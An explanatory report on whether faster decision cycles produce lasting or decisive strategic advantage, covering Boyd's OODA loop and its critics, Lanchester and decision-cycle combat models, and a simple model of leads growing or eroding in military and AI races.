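# Does Deciding Faster Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage?

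## What the question asks

Decision speed is how quickly a person or organisation can notice a change, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out. Armies train for it, trading firms compete on it in millionths of a second, and AI companies race to shorten the time between models, all to gain an edge over rivals. People disagree about how long such an edge lasts and whether being faster can ever put a rival so far behind that it cannot recover.

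On one view, the side that decides faster wins and keeps winning. The US Department of War (2026) took this position in a memorandum on artificial intelligence from its secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 9 January 2026. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to treat its cycle times as "decisive variables", to get the newest commercial AI models to its forces within 30 days of their public release, and to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not specify whether "alignment" meant AI systems following their instructions or offices agreeing with one another. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, from the National Defense University, Annett (2026) similarly forecasts that differences in the capability and speed of decision-making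 "will prove to be decisive".

The opposing view is that rivals adapt and the lead disappears. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that "every innovation spurs counter-innovations to limit its effects". He grants that artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, would certainly decide faster than people do, but he doubts how much that speed would help. He argues that any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other, and that nothing on the battlefield survives for long between strong opponents.

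These positions are closer than they sound. If the race Hegseth describes continues for the foreseeable future, the leader will have to keep renewing its lead, and such a lead may never be decisive. Ayish and Fox (2026), in *What the Pentagon Can Learn from the IDF*, accept the sceptics' premise, that Israel now fights in conditions where "superiority is temporary", and conclude that the United States should learn and adapt faster. Weisiger himself expects real gains from advanced AI, and a widening gap between armies that use it well and armies unprepared for modern war. Hardly anyone thinks speed is worthless, so the open question is whether a lead in speed compounds until rivals can no longer recover, or whether they cancel it first.

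### Decision cycles and tempo

A decision cycle is the time from noticing something to acting on it, including the time spent interpreting it and choosing a response. Suppose a drone camera picks up a truck. An analyst works out that the truck carries a missile launcher, a commander chooses an aircraft to attack it, and the pilot fires. The cycle runs from the first image to the shot. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd gave the best-known description of these steps, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Shortening any step shortens the cycle, so software that sorts drone footage increases decision speed even though it doesn't choose the response.

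Automation makes decision speed harder to measure. White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes systems that fire automatically once a prediction passes a preset confidence level. A person still decides, but beforehand, by setting the conditions under which the machine may act. The cycle looks almost instantaneous because the slow part, the human decision, has already happened.

A short decision cycle has no value in itself. According to *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on tactics, speed has military meaning only if one side acts faster than the other. Its example is the British army in the Falkland Islands in 1982, which moved slowly across bad ground in terrible weather, with soldiers carrying much of the equipment. The British were still the faster side because the Argentine forces barely moved after taking up their positions.

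Two rivals can both become much faster without changing their relative speed. Suppose one headquarters needs 60 minutes to go from a sighting to a strike and its rival needs 90. Both buy the same software and become six times faster, so they now need 10 minutes and 15. The quicker side still completes three cycles for every two of its rival's, but its head start has shrunk from 30 minutes to five. Whether that lead still matters depends on what the rival can do in five minutes.

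Tempo is the pace of one side's actions relative to the other side's ability to respond. Official definitions differ a little. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* defines it as speed over time, "the consistent ability to operate quickly", while the U.S. Army defines it as speed and rhythm over time relative to the enemy. Both include duration, so a single quick strike does not count as tempo.

Timing matters as well as speed. The U.S. Marine Corps warns that defenders who counterattack too soon only push the attackers back, when waiting a little longer would have let them cut the attackers off. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues more generally that a side can go through its own decision cycle so fast that its actions lose any connection with what the opponent is doing. No side can keep up its top speed indefinitely, because people tire and fuel runs out. Fighting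 therefore alternates between fast and slow periods, and each slow period gives the other side a chance to recover.

### Three things called speed

A good deal of the quarrel comes from using one word for three activities.

When they think of deciding faster, most people picture decisions within a fight, such as a pilot turning first or a battery firing before an enemy launcher drives away. These decisions take anywhere from a fraction of a second to a few days, and the benefit goes to the unit in the fight.

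Adapting methods between fights takes longer and involves far more people. It begins when a force finds out that something has stopped working and ends when the whole force is doing it differently, with new software, new radio frequencies, another drone design or a rewritten manual. *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt (March 2026), bases its case on the distinction between this kind of adaptation and decisions made during a fight. It argues that an enemy countermeasure can instantly undo a brilliant battlefield decision, but an institution that can field its next change before the enemy has answered the last one holds a "durable advantage". The report proposes a loop in which combat produces data, engineers use the data to update tactics and software, and the updates reach the force before the opponent can react. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from SCSP,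 an American think tank concerned with technology and national security, says more bluntly that the force that adapts overnight "will crush" one whose purchases take years.

A force can make decisions very quickly and still be very bad at adapting. For example, a gun crew might fire ten seconds after a sighting, but with shells whose guidance the enemy learned to jam last month, and its army might need two years to buy a replacement.

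Speed can also mean doing research faster, which shortens the time it takes to invent a capability that nobody had before. The line between research and adaptation is blurry (a software patch written overnight could count as either), but research can open a gap that no rearrangement of existing tools will close. AI research may also produce systems that help with the next round of research. Claims about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, rely on that possibility. *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, holds it plausible that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

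The Department of War's memorandum does not distinguish between these kinds of speed. One of its projects would put AI agents to work on battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, which is speed within a fight. Another would turn intelligence about enemy weapons into new weapons "in hours not years", which is speed between fights. The 30-day rule for new models is a way to benefit from somebody else's research speed. "Speed wins" might be true of only some of these.

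Sceptics such as Weisiger point to counter-innovation, but Clark and colleagues can agree and reply that the side which counter-innovates faster will come out ahead. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can keep a lead in adapting. Clark and colleagues note that the technology that makes rapid adaptation possible, such as cloud computing and AI, is on sale nearly everywhere, so they place the advantage in the organisation that uses it. That advantage will be short if rivals can build such an organisation about as easily as they can copy a drone, but otherwise it may last for years.

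### What would count as decisive

"Decisive" also covers successes of very different sizes. The U.S. Marine Corps' *The Theory of War* distinguishes three levels of war. Tactics is the art of winning engagements and battles, the operational level is where commanders use those results to win campaigns, and strategy is about winning wars and securing peace. Success at one level need not lead to success at the next. Weisiger observes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, and not for lack of military capacity.

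A lead can also last a long time without ending the contest. A country might have an air force that would beat any neighbour's for thirty years, and gain a great deal from it. Its neighbours might fly less and bargain more carefully, but still govern themselves, trade with whom they like and refuse most of what the stronger country asks for.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "decisive strategic advantage" its current meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Under this definition, a state or company might have such an advantage and decline to use it.

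That makes past cases hard to judge. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggested that the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. On this view, it could have struck Soviet cities, built more bombs while the Soviet Union was recovering, and come to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. The disagreement is hard to settle because the United States never tried this.

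*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) offers a stricter test, in which the holder must have an effective reply to every move its opponents could make. This is a very high bar, because a single move without a reply is enough to fail it, and today the obvious candidate is nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses a narrower term, "decisive military advantage", for the advantage a state with superintelligent AI would have over states without it. Even this requires the AI to undermine a nuclear power's ability to make a credible threat of striking back. The standard also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

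The Department of War's goal is vaguer. Hegseth's memorandum uses "dominance" throughout without defining it, and the accompanying announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promises to "extend our lead". An extended lead can still fall far short of the decisive strategic advantage Bostrom described. Hegseth could be right that speed wins wars, and the faster army could keep winning most of its battles, even if Weisiger is right that no such advantage is coming.

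### From a faster decision to dominance

For decision speed to lead all the way to a decisive strategic advantage, four things have to hold:

1. Faster decisions become faster effective action.
2. The gain from that action carries over beyond the occasion that produced it.
3. The gain helps to produce the next gain.
4. Rivals fail to copy, blunt or block the advantage in time.

A faster decision still has to lead to effective action, and that step is easy to overlook. An order issued in one minute instead of sixty changes little if the aircraft need three hours to arrive, and it does harm if it sends them to the wrong place. NATO's command-and-control centre, C2COE, thinks the gain depends on the level of command. AI can bring the sequence from detecting a target to firing on it close to real time. But for the headquarters running a campaign, where the quality and timing of assessments matter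 most, speeding up the decision itself "changes nothing".

The result of a fight carries over if it lasts after the fight ends. Destroying an enemy's only bridge carries over, at least until the enemy builds another. Winning an exchange of fire and then withdrawing may leave both sides about where they were, and a side can do that many times without getting closer to winning the war.

The requirement that one gain help produce the next distinguishes a growing lead from a string of wins. A U.S. Marine Corps manual teaches that exploiting an opportunity creates a growing number of further opportunities. But the same manual explains that an attack generally weakens as it advances, because the attackers lose troops and use up fuel and ammunition, until it reaches a "culminating point" at which they have to stop and defend themselves. Success can therefore make the next success easier or harder,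 and which effect is stronger will vary with the kind of contest.

Rivals can respond by becoming equally fast, but they have other options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that competitors will steal a leading AI company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and so catch up without matching its research. Rivals can also hide, disperse, jam the faster side's systems or feed it false data. They can threaten enough damage to deter it from pressing its advantage. A response works only if it comes before the contest is over.

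The full claim requires all four conditions to hold, which makes it much more demanding than any one of them. If each has a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, the full claim has only about a 24 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). These figures are invented, and using the same figure for every condition can make the full claim look too unlikely, because the last condition depends heavily on the third. A lead that doubles every week leaves rivals far less time to respond than one that grows by two per cent a year, so someone who expects very fast growth has good reason to put the chance that rivals fail well above 70 per cent.

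## Why deciding faster can win a fight

John Boyd, the fighter pilot behind the OODA loop, made the best-known case that faster decisions win fights. He published almost nothing. He gave more than 1,500 briefings, some lasting hours, but didn't write down the commentary on his slides, so his readers still argue about what he meant. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) transcribes recordings of the main briefings. Many of the slides appear in *The Essence of Strategy* (2017) by Chet Richards, who knew Boyd well and drew the final OODA diagram on a computer from Boyd's pencil sketch.

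### From dogfights to "fast transients"

Boyd's favourite example came from the Korean War, in which he had flown the F-86 Sabre. Its main opponent, the Soviet-built MiG-15, climbed and accelerated better and in many conditions turned more tightly. The US Air Force nevertheless credited its Sabres with about ten victories for every loss. As Robinson recounts in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Boyd did not think better training could explain so large a margin, and he attributed it to two features of the aircraft. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a wider view, and its hydraulic controls let him switch between manoeuvres with little effort. He could therefore see what the MiG was doing and respond sooner. Boyd believed that after a few exchanges the MiG pilot could no longer keep up and became disoriented.

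In a 1976 briefing on air combat, Boyd generalised this into "fast transients". A fast transient is a quick change from one state of flight to another, such as from a fast climb to a hard turn that sheds speed. According to *Fast transients?* (2010), a post on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas, he thought a fighter had to be able to lose energy as well as gain it, and above all to switch quickly between the two. A pilot who slows abruptly can make a pursuer fly past and become the target.

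In his next chart, Boyd extended the idea beyond aircraft. He wrote that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than one's adversaries, or "inside our adversaries' time scales". In later slides he called this getting inside the opponent's loop, which means changing the situation before the opponent has finished responding to the last change. Richards reports that Boyd saw the same effect in the trials of two American prototype fighters in 1974, in Israel's hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976 and in the German defeat of France in 1940.

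### Why confusion should build up

Boyd's explanation was psychological. People in a fight act on a mental picture of what is happening. If the other side is dangerous and changes the situation quickly enough, that picture goes out of date before they can use it. The slower side sees its responses fail without knowing why. Boyd expected its doubt to turn into mistrust and fear, and eventually into collapse.

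In the earlier example of two headquarters, the quicker one, Blue, has a 10-minute cycle and the slower one, Red, has a 15-minute cycle. Every response Red makes is late, because Blue has moved again in the meantime. But Red doesn't get any later, because Blue makes three moves to Red's two however long the fight goes on.

That can be enough to win if each move does lasting damage. The historian Martin van Creveld compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's, and such a player soon runs out of pieces. Boyd's idea that confusion builds from one cycle to the next, however, requires Red's cycle to lengthen. As an invented example, each failed response might make Red's commanders trust their reports a little less and spend another five minutes checking them. After three failures Red needs 30 minutes, and Blue now moves three times for each response.

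One of Boyd's models was Genghis Khan's invasion of the Khwarazmian state in Central Asia in 1219–20. The Mongols were outnumbered and advanced in widely separated columns, which should have let the defenders destroy them one at a time. Boyd argued that the Mongols succeeded because they had better mobility, intelligence and communications, and spread terror and false reports ahead of their columns. The defenders couldn't tell where the main threat was, so they never took advantage of their larger numbers.

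Boyd's list of blitzkrieg campaigns (fast armoured attacks that break through and keep going) gives some evidence of how long such confusion lasts. He counted twelve successes and five failures. Four of the failures were German attacks that came soon after a German success in the same theatre, three in Russia and one in North Africa. In those four cases, the defenders recovered within months from whatever disorder the first attacks had caused.

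An opponent can also avoid a dogfight. Erich Hartmann, a German pilot with 352 credited victories in the Second World War, followed a cycle of seeing, deciding, attacking and breaking away. If the enemy spotted him first, he pulled away and waited for a better chance, which he called a "coffee break". Robinson points out that this cycle looks almost identical to the OODA loop but had the opposite purpose, since Hartmann used it to avoid dogfights. MiG pilots in Korea often stayed away from the Sabres too, because their task was to stop the bombers. A pilot who leaves after one exchange doesn't stay long enough for confusion to build.

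### Orientation and relative tempo

In a 1978 briefing, Boyd described an "observation-decision-action loop" and did not mention orientation, the step in which a person makes sense of what they have observed. Orientation was at the centre of his last diagram, finished in January 1996. In that diagram it draws on cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information and the ability to take ideas apart and recombine them. It also shapes what the person notices. One arrow runs from orientation to action and bypasses the decision step, because experienced people often act without consciously choosing.

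Richards, writing on the website that carries Spinney's *Speed versus Quickness*, counts 319 slides that Boyd made before this final briefing. The phrase "OODA loop" appears by itself on only five of them, and Boyd defined it on none. Elsewhere it nearly always follows the word "inside", as in "operating inside their OODA loops". So for most of his career, Boyd used the phrase to describe a relation between two opponents.

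Boyd began his list of fundamental concepts with "Compress own time and stretch-out adversary time". The second half matters because a side can improve its relative tempo just by slowing its opponent. Grant Hammond, Boyd's biographer, complains in his foreword to Brown and Osinga that many people have misread Boyd's OODA loop as advice to go faster. Boyd wanted variety, harmony and initiative as well as rapidity.

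Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, goes further and argues that a slower side can beat a faster one. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies spent months convincing the German high command that the invasion would come at the Pas de Calais. They invented an army under General Patton, faked its radio traffic, and used decoded German messages to check whether the deception was working. German units in the field reacted faster than Allied ones, but their high command held back the armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead. Six months later, the Germans planned their Ardennes offensive over secure telephone lines, so the Allies could no longer follow their thinking and the attack surprised them.

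Spinney concludes that the Allies had the "quicker" loop in Normandy because they controlled the pace and shape of events. This answers the objection to Boyd that raw speed often loses, but it defines the quicker side as the one in control. "The quicker side wins" then becomes close to a tautology, and no battle could count against it. The claim that deciding faster by the clock helps is easier to test, and it is the claim that matters to armies buying faster software. Normandy shows that a side that decides faster by the clock can lose to deception, but not that clock speed is worthless, since Spinney himself allows that the faster side might recover if its deceiver fails to follow up.

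### How many loops does an army have?

Osinga's introduction to the transcripts cites one of Boyd's critics, the British army officer Jim Storr, who asserted in 2001 that real armies have no OODA loops because they make many decisions at once at several levels of command. The headquarters of a division of perhaps 15,000 soldiers might need a day to produce a new plan. If the division observed, oriented, decided and acted in sequence, it would do something new only once a day. In practice, its companies shift position and its guns change targets every few minutes, while one group of staff officers runs today's battle and another plans tomorrow's. An enemy whose headquarters plans twice as fast may therefore gain much less than the loop suggests.

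Osinga replies that critics mistake "rapid OODA looping" for the whole theory. Boyd expected an army to contain many decision-makers, and much of his later work is about letting them act without waiting for one another. He borrowed the German practice of mission orders, in which a superior sets the goal and leaves the method to the subordinate. Richards gives the example of a lieutenant ordered to take a village by five in the afternoon. The lieutenant answers that he is short two heavy machine guns and may need until seven. The commander agrees and asks him to report progress, but doesn't tell him how to take the village. On a large scale, this works only if the officers understand the situation in much the same way, because otherwise their separate initiatives will conflict.

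This is a good answer to Storr, but it is inconsistent with the simplest version of the theory, because an army with many overlapping loops has no single decision speed. Its effective speed depends on how well the loops fit together.

Storr also called it "tenuous" to draw conclusions about the command of large formations from the design of aircraft. A dogfight involves a few people who can see each other and ends in minutes, whereas an army's commander relies on reports from others and may wait days to see the result of an order. Boyd's defenders reply that air combat gave him a hypothesis, which he then checked against military history from Alexander the Great onwards. But he chose the cases himself, and Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who admire him, concede in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that his selection was somewhat biased.

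Greenwood and Hoffman find Boyd's ideas strongest on tactics. They argue that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on identifying the right problem, and that it emerges from discussion among commanders, allies and staff. For strategy, they propose replacing Boyd's loop with a cycle of discovery, design, decision and dissemination, in which planners also monitor the results. If they are right, the gain from faster decisions should shrink as one moves from tactics to strategy.

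### The quarrel over Boyd's history

In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Stephen Robinson, an Australian army officer and historian, argued that Boyd built his theory on the self-serving memoirs of German generals and the writings of the British author Basil Liddell Hart. In 1979 and 1980, Boyd and his circle met two of those generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, who contradicted much of what the group believed about blitzkrieg. Robinson accused Boyd of ignoring them.

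Ian Brown, a US Marine officer who has studied Boyd's papers, replied to Robinson in *Opportunity Lost* (2021). Robinson had judged Boyd's spoken argument from a 1978 recording, made before those meetings. Boyd's papers include 33 versions of the slides for the same briefing, several from after the meetings, and 44 versions of his other briefings, all from after 1980. In a recording from around 1986, Boyd called Liddell Hart's book on strategy "a lot of garbage". But Brown accepts that the generals' testimony raises valid questions about the theory.

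Brown's reply answers the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of bad history. He proves that Robinson skipped most of the later material, but he doesn't point to any place in it where Boyd rethought the German cases. The slides that Richards reproduces, from a version he dates to December 1986, still present blitzkrieg as a model to copy.

The Korean evidence is weaker. In a later article on the air war, Robinson reviewed the newer research and withdrew his earlier acceptance of the ten-to-one ratio. Estimates now range from 1.1 to about 5.8 MiGs lost per Sabre lost, with one older study at 8.2. Air force commanders had treated the count as a measure of success and lowered the standard for a victory, while Sabres that returned too damaged to fly again did not count as combat losses. Some MiGs crashed because they became unstable at very high speed and went into a spin. Sabres shot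 down others by waiting above Chinese airfields and attacking during take-off and landing, which has little to do with out-thinking an opponent in a dogfight.

One pair of figures especially weakens Boyd's explanation. The historians Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson estimate that Sabres shot down only 1.4 MiGs per loss against two elite Soviet divisions, but about nine per loss against all other MiG units. Both groups flew MiG-15s, so the canopy and controls cannot explain the sixfold difference. Much of it presumably came from the pilots. A follower of Boyd could answer that experience is part of orientation, and that novices, unlike veterans, got lost in their loops. That may well be true, but it attributes the difference to the pilots' training instead of the aircraft that supposedly sped up the loop, and training helps a pilot in many ways besides speed.

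Boyd denied that the loop came from Korea. In the margin of a critique, he wrote that it came from anomalies in the flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. But the origin of the idea doesn't determine how well it is supported, and Korea was the most prominent example in his 1978 briefing. The loop remains a plausible account of how one pilot can outpace another, but its support is much weaker than its fame suggests, and it provides no measure of how much a given lead is worth.

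### The Lanchester equations

Mathematical models can be used to estimate the size of the advantage. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) combines a standard model of combat with a model of decision cycles. Several of the researchers work for Australia's defence science agency.

The combat model comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it in 1916. Let B and R be the number of Blue and Red units still fighting. Each Blue unit puts Red units out of action at a rate b, its lethality, and each Red unit does the same to Blue at a rate r. Then

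dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

The Lanchester square law describes a battle in which each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. Suppose Blue has B units with lethality b, and Red has R units with lethality r. Then bB² and rR² both fall at the rate 2brBR, so the difference between them stays constant. If bB² is larger at the start, Blue still has units left when Red has none, and Blue wins. A side's strength is therefore its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers, so having twice as many units is worth as much as having weapons four times as lethal.

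Suppose 1,000 Blue units meet 500 Red units with equal weapons. Under Lanchester's equations, Blue destroys all 500 and has √(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 units left, a loss of only 134. Each unit Red loses also reduces the fire on Blue, so Blue's advantage grows as the battle goes on. The equations assume that every unit can aim at an enemy within range, that neither side reinforces or retreats, and that they fight until one side is destroyed. Real battles seldom meet all of these conditions.

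### Adding the decision cycle

The model of decision cycles, named after the physicists Kuramoto and Sakaguchi, describes how oscillators with different natural rhythms fall into step. Ahern and colleagues treat each decision-maker as a point travelling round a circle, where one lap is one trip through the OODA loop. The point's speed is

natural pace − σ × Σ sin(θ − θ<sub>colleague</sub>) − ζ × Σ sin(θ − θ<sub>enemy</sub> − φ)

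Here θ is the point's position on the circle, and Σ sums over everyone the decision-maker is linked to. The number σ measures how strongly colleagues pull one another into step, and ζ measures how closely a decision-maker tracks the enemy. The angle φ is the lead the decision-maker is trying to gain over the enemy.

To join the two models, Ahern and colleagues split lethality into a physical part, set by the weapons, and an organisational part, set by the state of the decision cycles. They multiply the two together. Blue's organisational part is

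O(1 + sin D)/2

O measures how well Blue's decision-makers are synchronised. It is 1 if they are all at the same point in the cycle and 0 if they are scattered evenly round it. D is the angle by which Blue's average position is ahead of Red's. Red's organisational part has the same form, but it uses Red's synchronisation and has a minus sign in front of sin D, because when one side is ahead, the other is behind by the same angle.

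If both sides have equal weapons and perfect synchronisation (O = 1), each fights at half its possible lethality when neither has a lead. If Blue holds a steady lead of 30 degrees, sin D is 0.5, so Blue fights at 0.75 of its possible lethality and Red at 0.25, which makes Blue's units three times as lethal as Red's. Under the square law, this makes up for being outnumbered by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so a Blue force of 577 matches a Red force of 1,000. Thirty degrees is a twelfth of a decision cycle, or five minutes if the cycle lasts an hour.

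| Blue's lead | Blue's organisational part | Red's organisational part | Blue units needed to match 1,000 Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| 10° | 0.59 | 0.41 | 839 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 577 |
| 60° | 0.93 | 0.07 | 268 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 | any number |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 577 |
| 180° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,000 |

Blue's benefit peaks at a lead of 90 degrees, where Red's fire has no effect. It declines to nothing at 180 degrees, because being half a lap ahead on a circle is the same as being half a lap behind. Past 180 degrees, Blue is worse off than Red.

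Ahern and colleagues assumed, rather than derived, that a lead in the decision cycle makes a force more lethal. They also assumed the size of the effect and the angle at which it peaks. They chose the sine function over an alternative that levels off because the sine joins up smoothly after a full circle. Only the step from a threefold advantage in lethality to 577 against 1,000 follows from the mathematics, and that step relies on Lanchester's assumptions.

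The value of a lead depends heavily on that choice, as a related model shows. *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2022) uses (2 + sin D)/2, which never falls below one half, so a side that is behind always keeps some of its strength. If this formula is put into the Lanchester equations, a 30-degree lead lets a force of 775 match one of 1,000, and even the best possible lead, 90 degrees, only lowers the number needed to 577. McLennan-Smith and colleagues describe validating such models, including their own, as a challenge. Ahern and colleagues used invented forces and did not fit their model to any battle.

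Under these equations, a faster cycle does not by itself produce a steady lead. Suppose Blue takes 60 minutes to go round the loop, Red takes 90, and neither responds to the other. Blue gains 120 degrees every hour. Its advantage is greatest after 45 minutes and disappears after 90, and Blue is then at a disadvantage for the next 90 minutes, until it laps Red. A lead becomes steady only if the two sides track each other closely enough to overcome the difference in their natural pace. If both have the same pace, track each other equally closely and aim for the same lead of less than 90 degrees, the lead settles at zero.

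A force that pulls ahead early may do enough damage to win even if it cannot hold its lead, as Ahern and colleagues found in their simulations.

### What the simulations found

In Ahern and colleagues' main simulation, Blue was a strict chain of command with 21 decision-makers and strong ties. Red also had 21 decision-makers, but in a looser network with more ties that were each weaker. Both sides began with a strength of 2,100 and equal weapons, and Red's average natural pace was slightly faster. The researchers then varied the lead each side aimed for. Red won over a wider range of settings, mostly because its extra connections made it more robust. When Blue aimed for 45 degrees and Red for 30, Blue won. When both aimed for 90, neither could keep a steady lead. They repeatedly overtook each other, each gaining a brief advantage as it passed, and Red won because it had pulled ahead first.

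In other simulations, where forces could move their reserves, tight coordination helped only up to a point. In one, each side kept most of its strength in the rear. Closer coordination helped Blue bring its reserves forward quickly, but past a certain level, Blue's decision-makers were so busy coordinating with one another that Red got far ahead in the decision cycle and began to win.

In the hardest case for Blue, it spread its force thinly over 50 connected positions, while Red concentrated an equal force in five. Where they met, Red outnumbered Blue by more than five to one. Red did not try to get ahead in the decision cycle. With enough internal coordination, Blue could move its reserves in and win, even with slightly less lethal weapons, but only within a narrow range of settings. Moving the reserves faster did little to widen that range. Greater firepower was more dependable. According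 to Ahern and colleagues, a force that can raise its lethality without limit always beats an agile opponent eventually.

Ahern and colleagues also ran a version of the main simulation in which a force that lost units lost some of its ability to track the enemy. This is the closest the model comes to the growing confusion Boyd described. Blue had previously won the battle in which it aimed for a 45-degree lead and Red for 30, but in this version Red won. Blue stayed barely ahead for most of the fight, until Red, which had the better-connected network, drew level and Blue's coordination collapsed. If Red aimed for a lead of between about 54 and 90 degrees, it won whatever Blue did.

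In another version, losses made a force concentrate harder on the enemy. The two networks then performed almost equally well, and many battles ended in stalemate. When both sides aimed for 90 degrees, they kept returning to equal strength. After further losses, Red watched Blue so closely that Red's own decision-makers fell out of step with each other, and Red lost.

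## When a lead grows, settles or fades

Each simulation by Ahern and colleagues covers one battle, in which neither side can build new weapons or copy the other's methods. Rivals who fight for months or compete for years can do both. Whether a lead in speed grows, settles or fades then depends on how much of it carries over from one round to the next. A round could be a battle, a fighting season or a new generation of software.

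### A simple model

The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It tracks the faster side's lead in strength, meaning whatever matters most in the contest, such as working drones or research capacity. The lead, x, is the natural logarithm of the faster side's strength divided by the slower side's. It is 0 when the sides are equal, about 0.69 when the faster side is twice as strong, and about 1 when it is 2.7 times as strong.

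Three things change x from round to round. Being faster adds a fixed amount, s. The existing lead also makes further gains easier, as when an air force that has destroyed the enemy's radars can bomb more freely the next day. The feedback rate, a, is the share of the lead that this effect adds each round. Meanwhile the rival copies, finds countermeasures or steals secrets, and the erosion rate, c, is the share of the lead that disappears in these ways. Together,

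next round's x = (1 + a − c)x + s

Let s be 0.2, so that speed alone multiplies the ratio by about 1.22 each round. Suppose erosion is stronger than feedback, with a = 0.1 and c = 0.3. If the two sides start level, x is 0.2 after one round. In the next round the faster side keeps 80 per cent of that and adds another 0.2, bringing x to 0.36. Speed adds the same amount every round, but erosion takes a share of a growing lead, so each gain is smaller than the last. The lead settles where gains and losses are equal, at x = s/(c − a) = 1, so the ratio never exceeds about 2.7 to 1 even if the faster side stays faster for ever.

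If a and c change places, each round multiplies the lead by 1.2 before speed adds its 0.2, and the lead never settles.

| Round | Strength ratio if erosion is stronger | Strength ratio if feedback is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.93 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 4.43 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 180 |

After ten rounds with strong feedback, x is about 5.2, which makes the faster side 180 times as strong as its rival. But after two rounds the contests look almost the same, and few armies know their enemy's strength well enough to tell a strength ratio of 1.43 from one of 1.55. So a run of early successes is poor evidence that a lead will keep growing.

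Strong feedback can hurt the faster side if it starts far behind. Suppose x starts at −1.5, so the rival is about 4.5 times as strong. If erosion is stronger, the faster side catches up and is ahead by round five. If feedback is stronger, the faster side falls further behind every round, because feedback adds more to the rival's lead than speed takes away. With these numbers and stronger feedback, the faster side never recovers if its rival starts more than 2.7 times as strong.

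Zhang and Zhang (2026) find a similar tipping point in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. They model a market in which better AI models attract more users, whose feedback improves the models. If companies learn from this feedback faster than it goes out of date, evenly matched competition becomes unstable and the market moves towards a single winner.

### Two routes to dominance

The decisive threshold is the size of lead at which one side can end the contest for good before the other recovers. If feedback is stronger than erosion, the lead eventually passes any threshold. It passes a threshold of x = 1.2, or 3.3 to 1, in round five. If feedback and erosion are equal, the lead still passes any threshold, but more slowly, reaching 7.4 to 1 after ten rounds.

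If erosion is stronger, the faster side never reaches the threshold of 1.2, because its lead settles at 1. But if the threshold is only 0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, the faster side passes it in round four, when x is 0.59. It can then end the contest, even though its lead would not have grown much more. A side can therefore become dominant either through a lead that keeps growing or by using a temporary lead while it lasts.

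The temporary route depends heavily on timing. If the slower side becomes equally fast after round four, s drops to zero, and by round five x has fallen to 0.47, below the threshold. The leader therefore has one round to finish the contest. A leader whose final campaign takes two rounds misses its chance, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941. The threshold also depends on the goal, and is far higher for world domination than for seizing a province.

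In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a model with nearly the same structure to study whether rival powers could agree to pause AI development. The gap between a leader and a follower widens with the leader's progress and narrows with the follower's own research and with copying, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. The gap therefore settles at the difference between the two sides' speeds without copying, divided by the share that copying closes. If the leader gains five points a month, the follower gains one through its own research, and copying closes 10.6 per cent of the gap, the gap settles at about 38 points.

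Gan calculated the 10.6 per cent copying rate by assuming, as a published scenario does, that the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes and has to rely more on its own slower research.

Gan's scenario also illustrates that a temporary lead is decisive only if whoever holds it can do something with it while it lasts. In one simulation, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues and overtakes it after about a year. The follower then has no one to copy, so the leader, once it restarts, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6.

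### Do leaders or laggards try harder?

The simple model leaves out luck and holds s, a and c fixed, as if neither side changed its behaviour when it got ahead or fell behind. Economists have studied these changes in behaviour closely, mainly in companies competing to develop better products.

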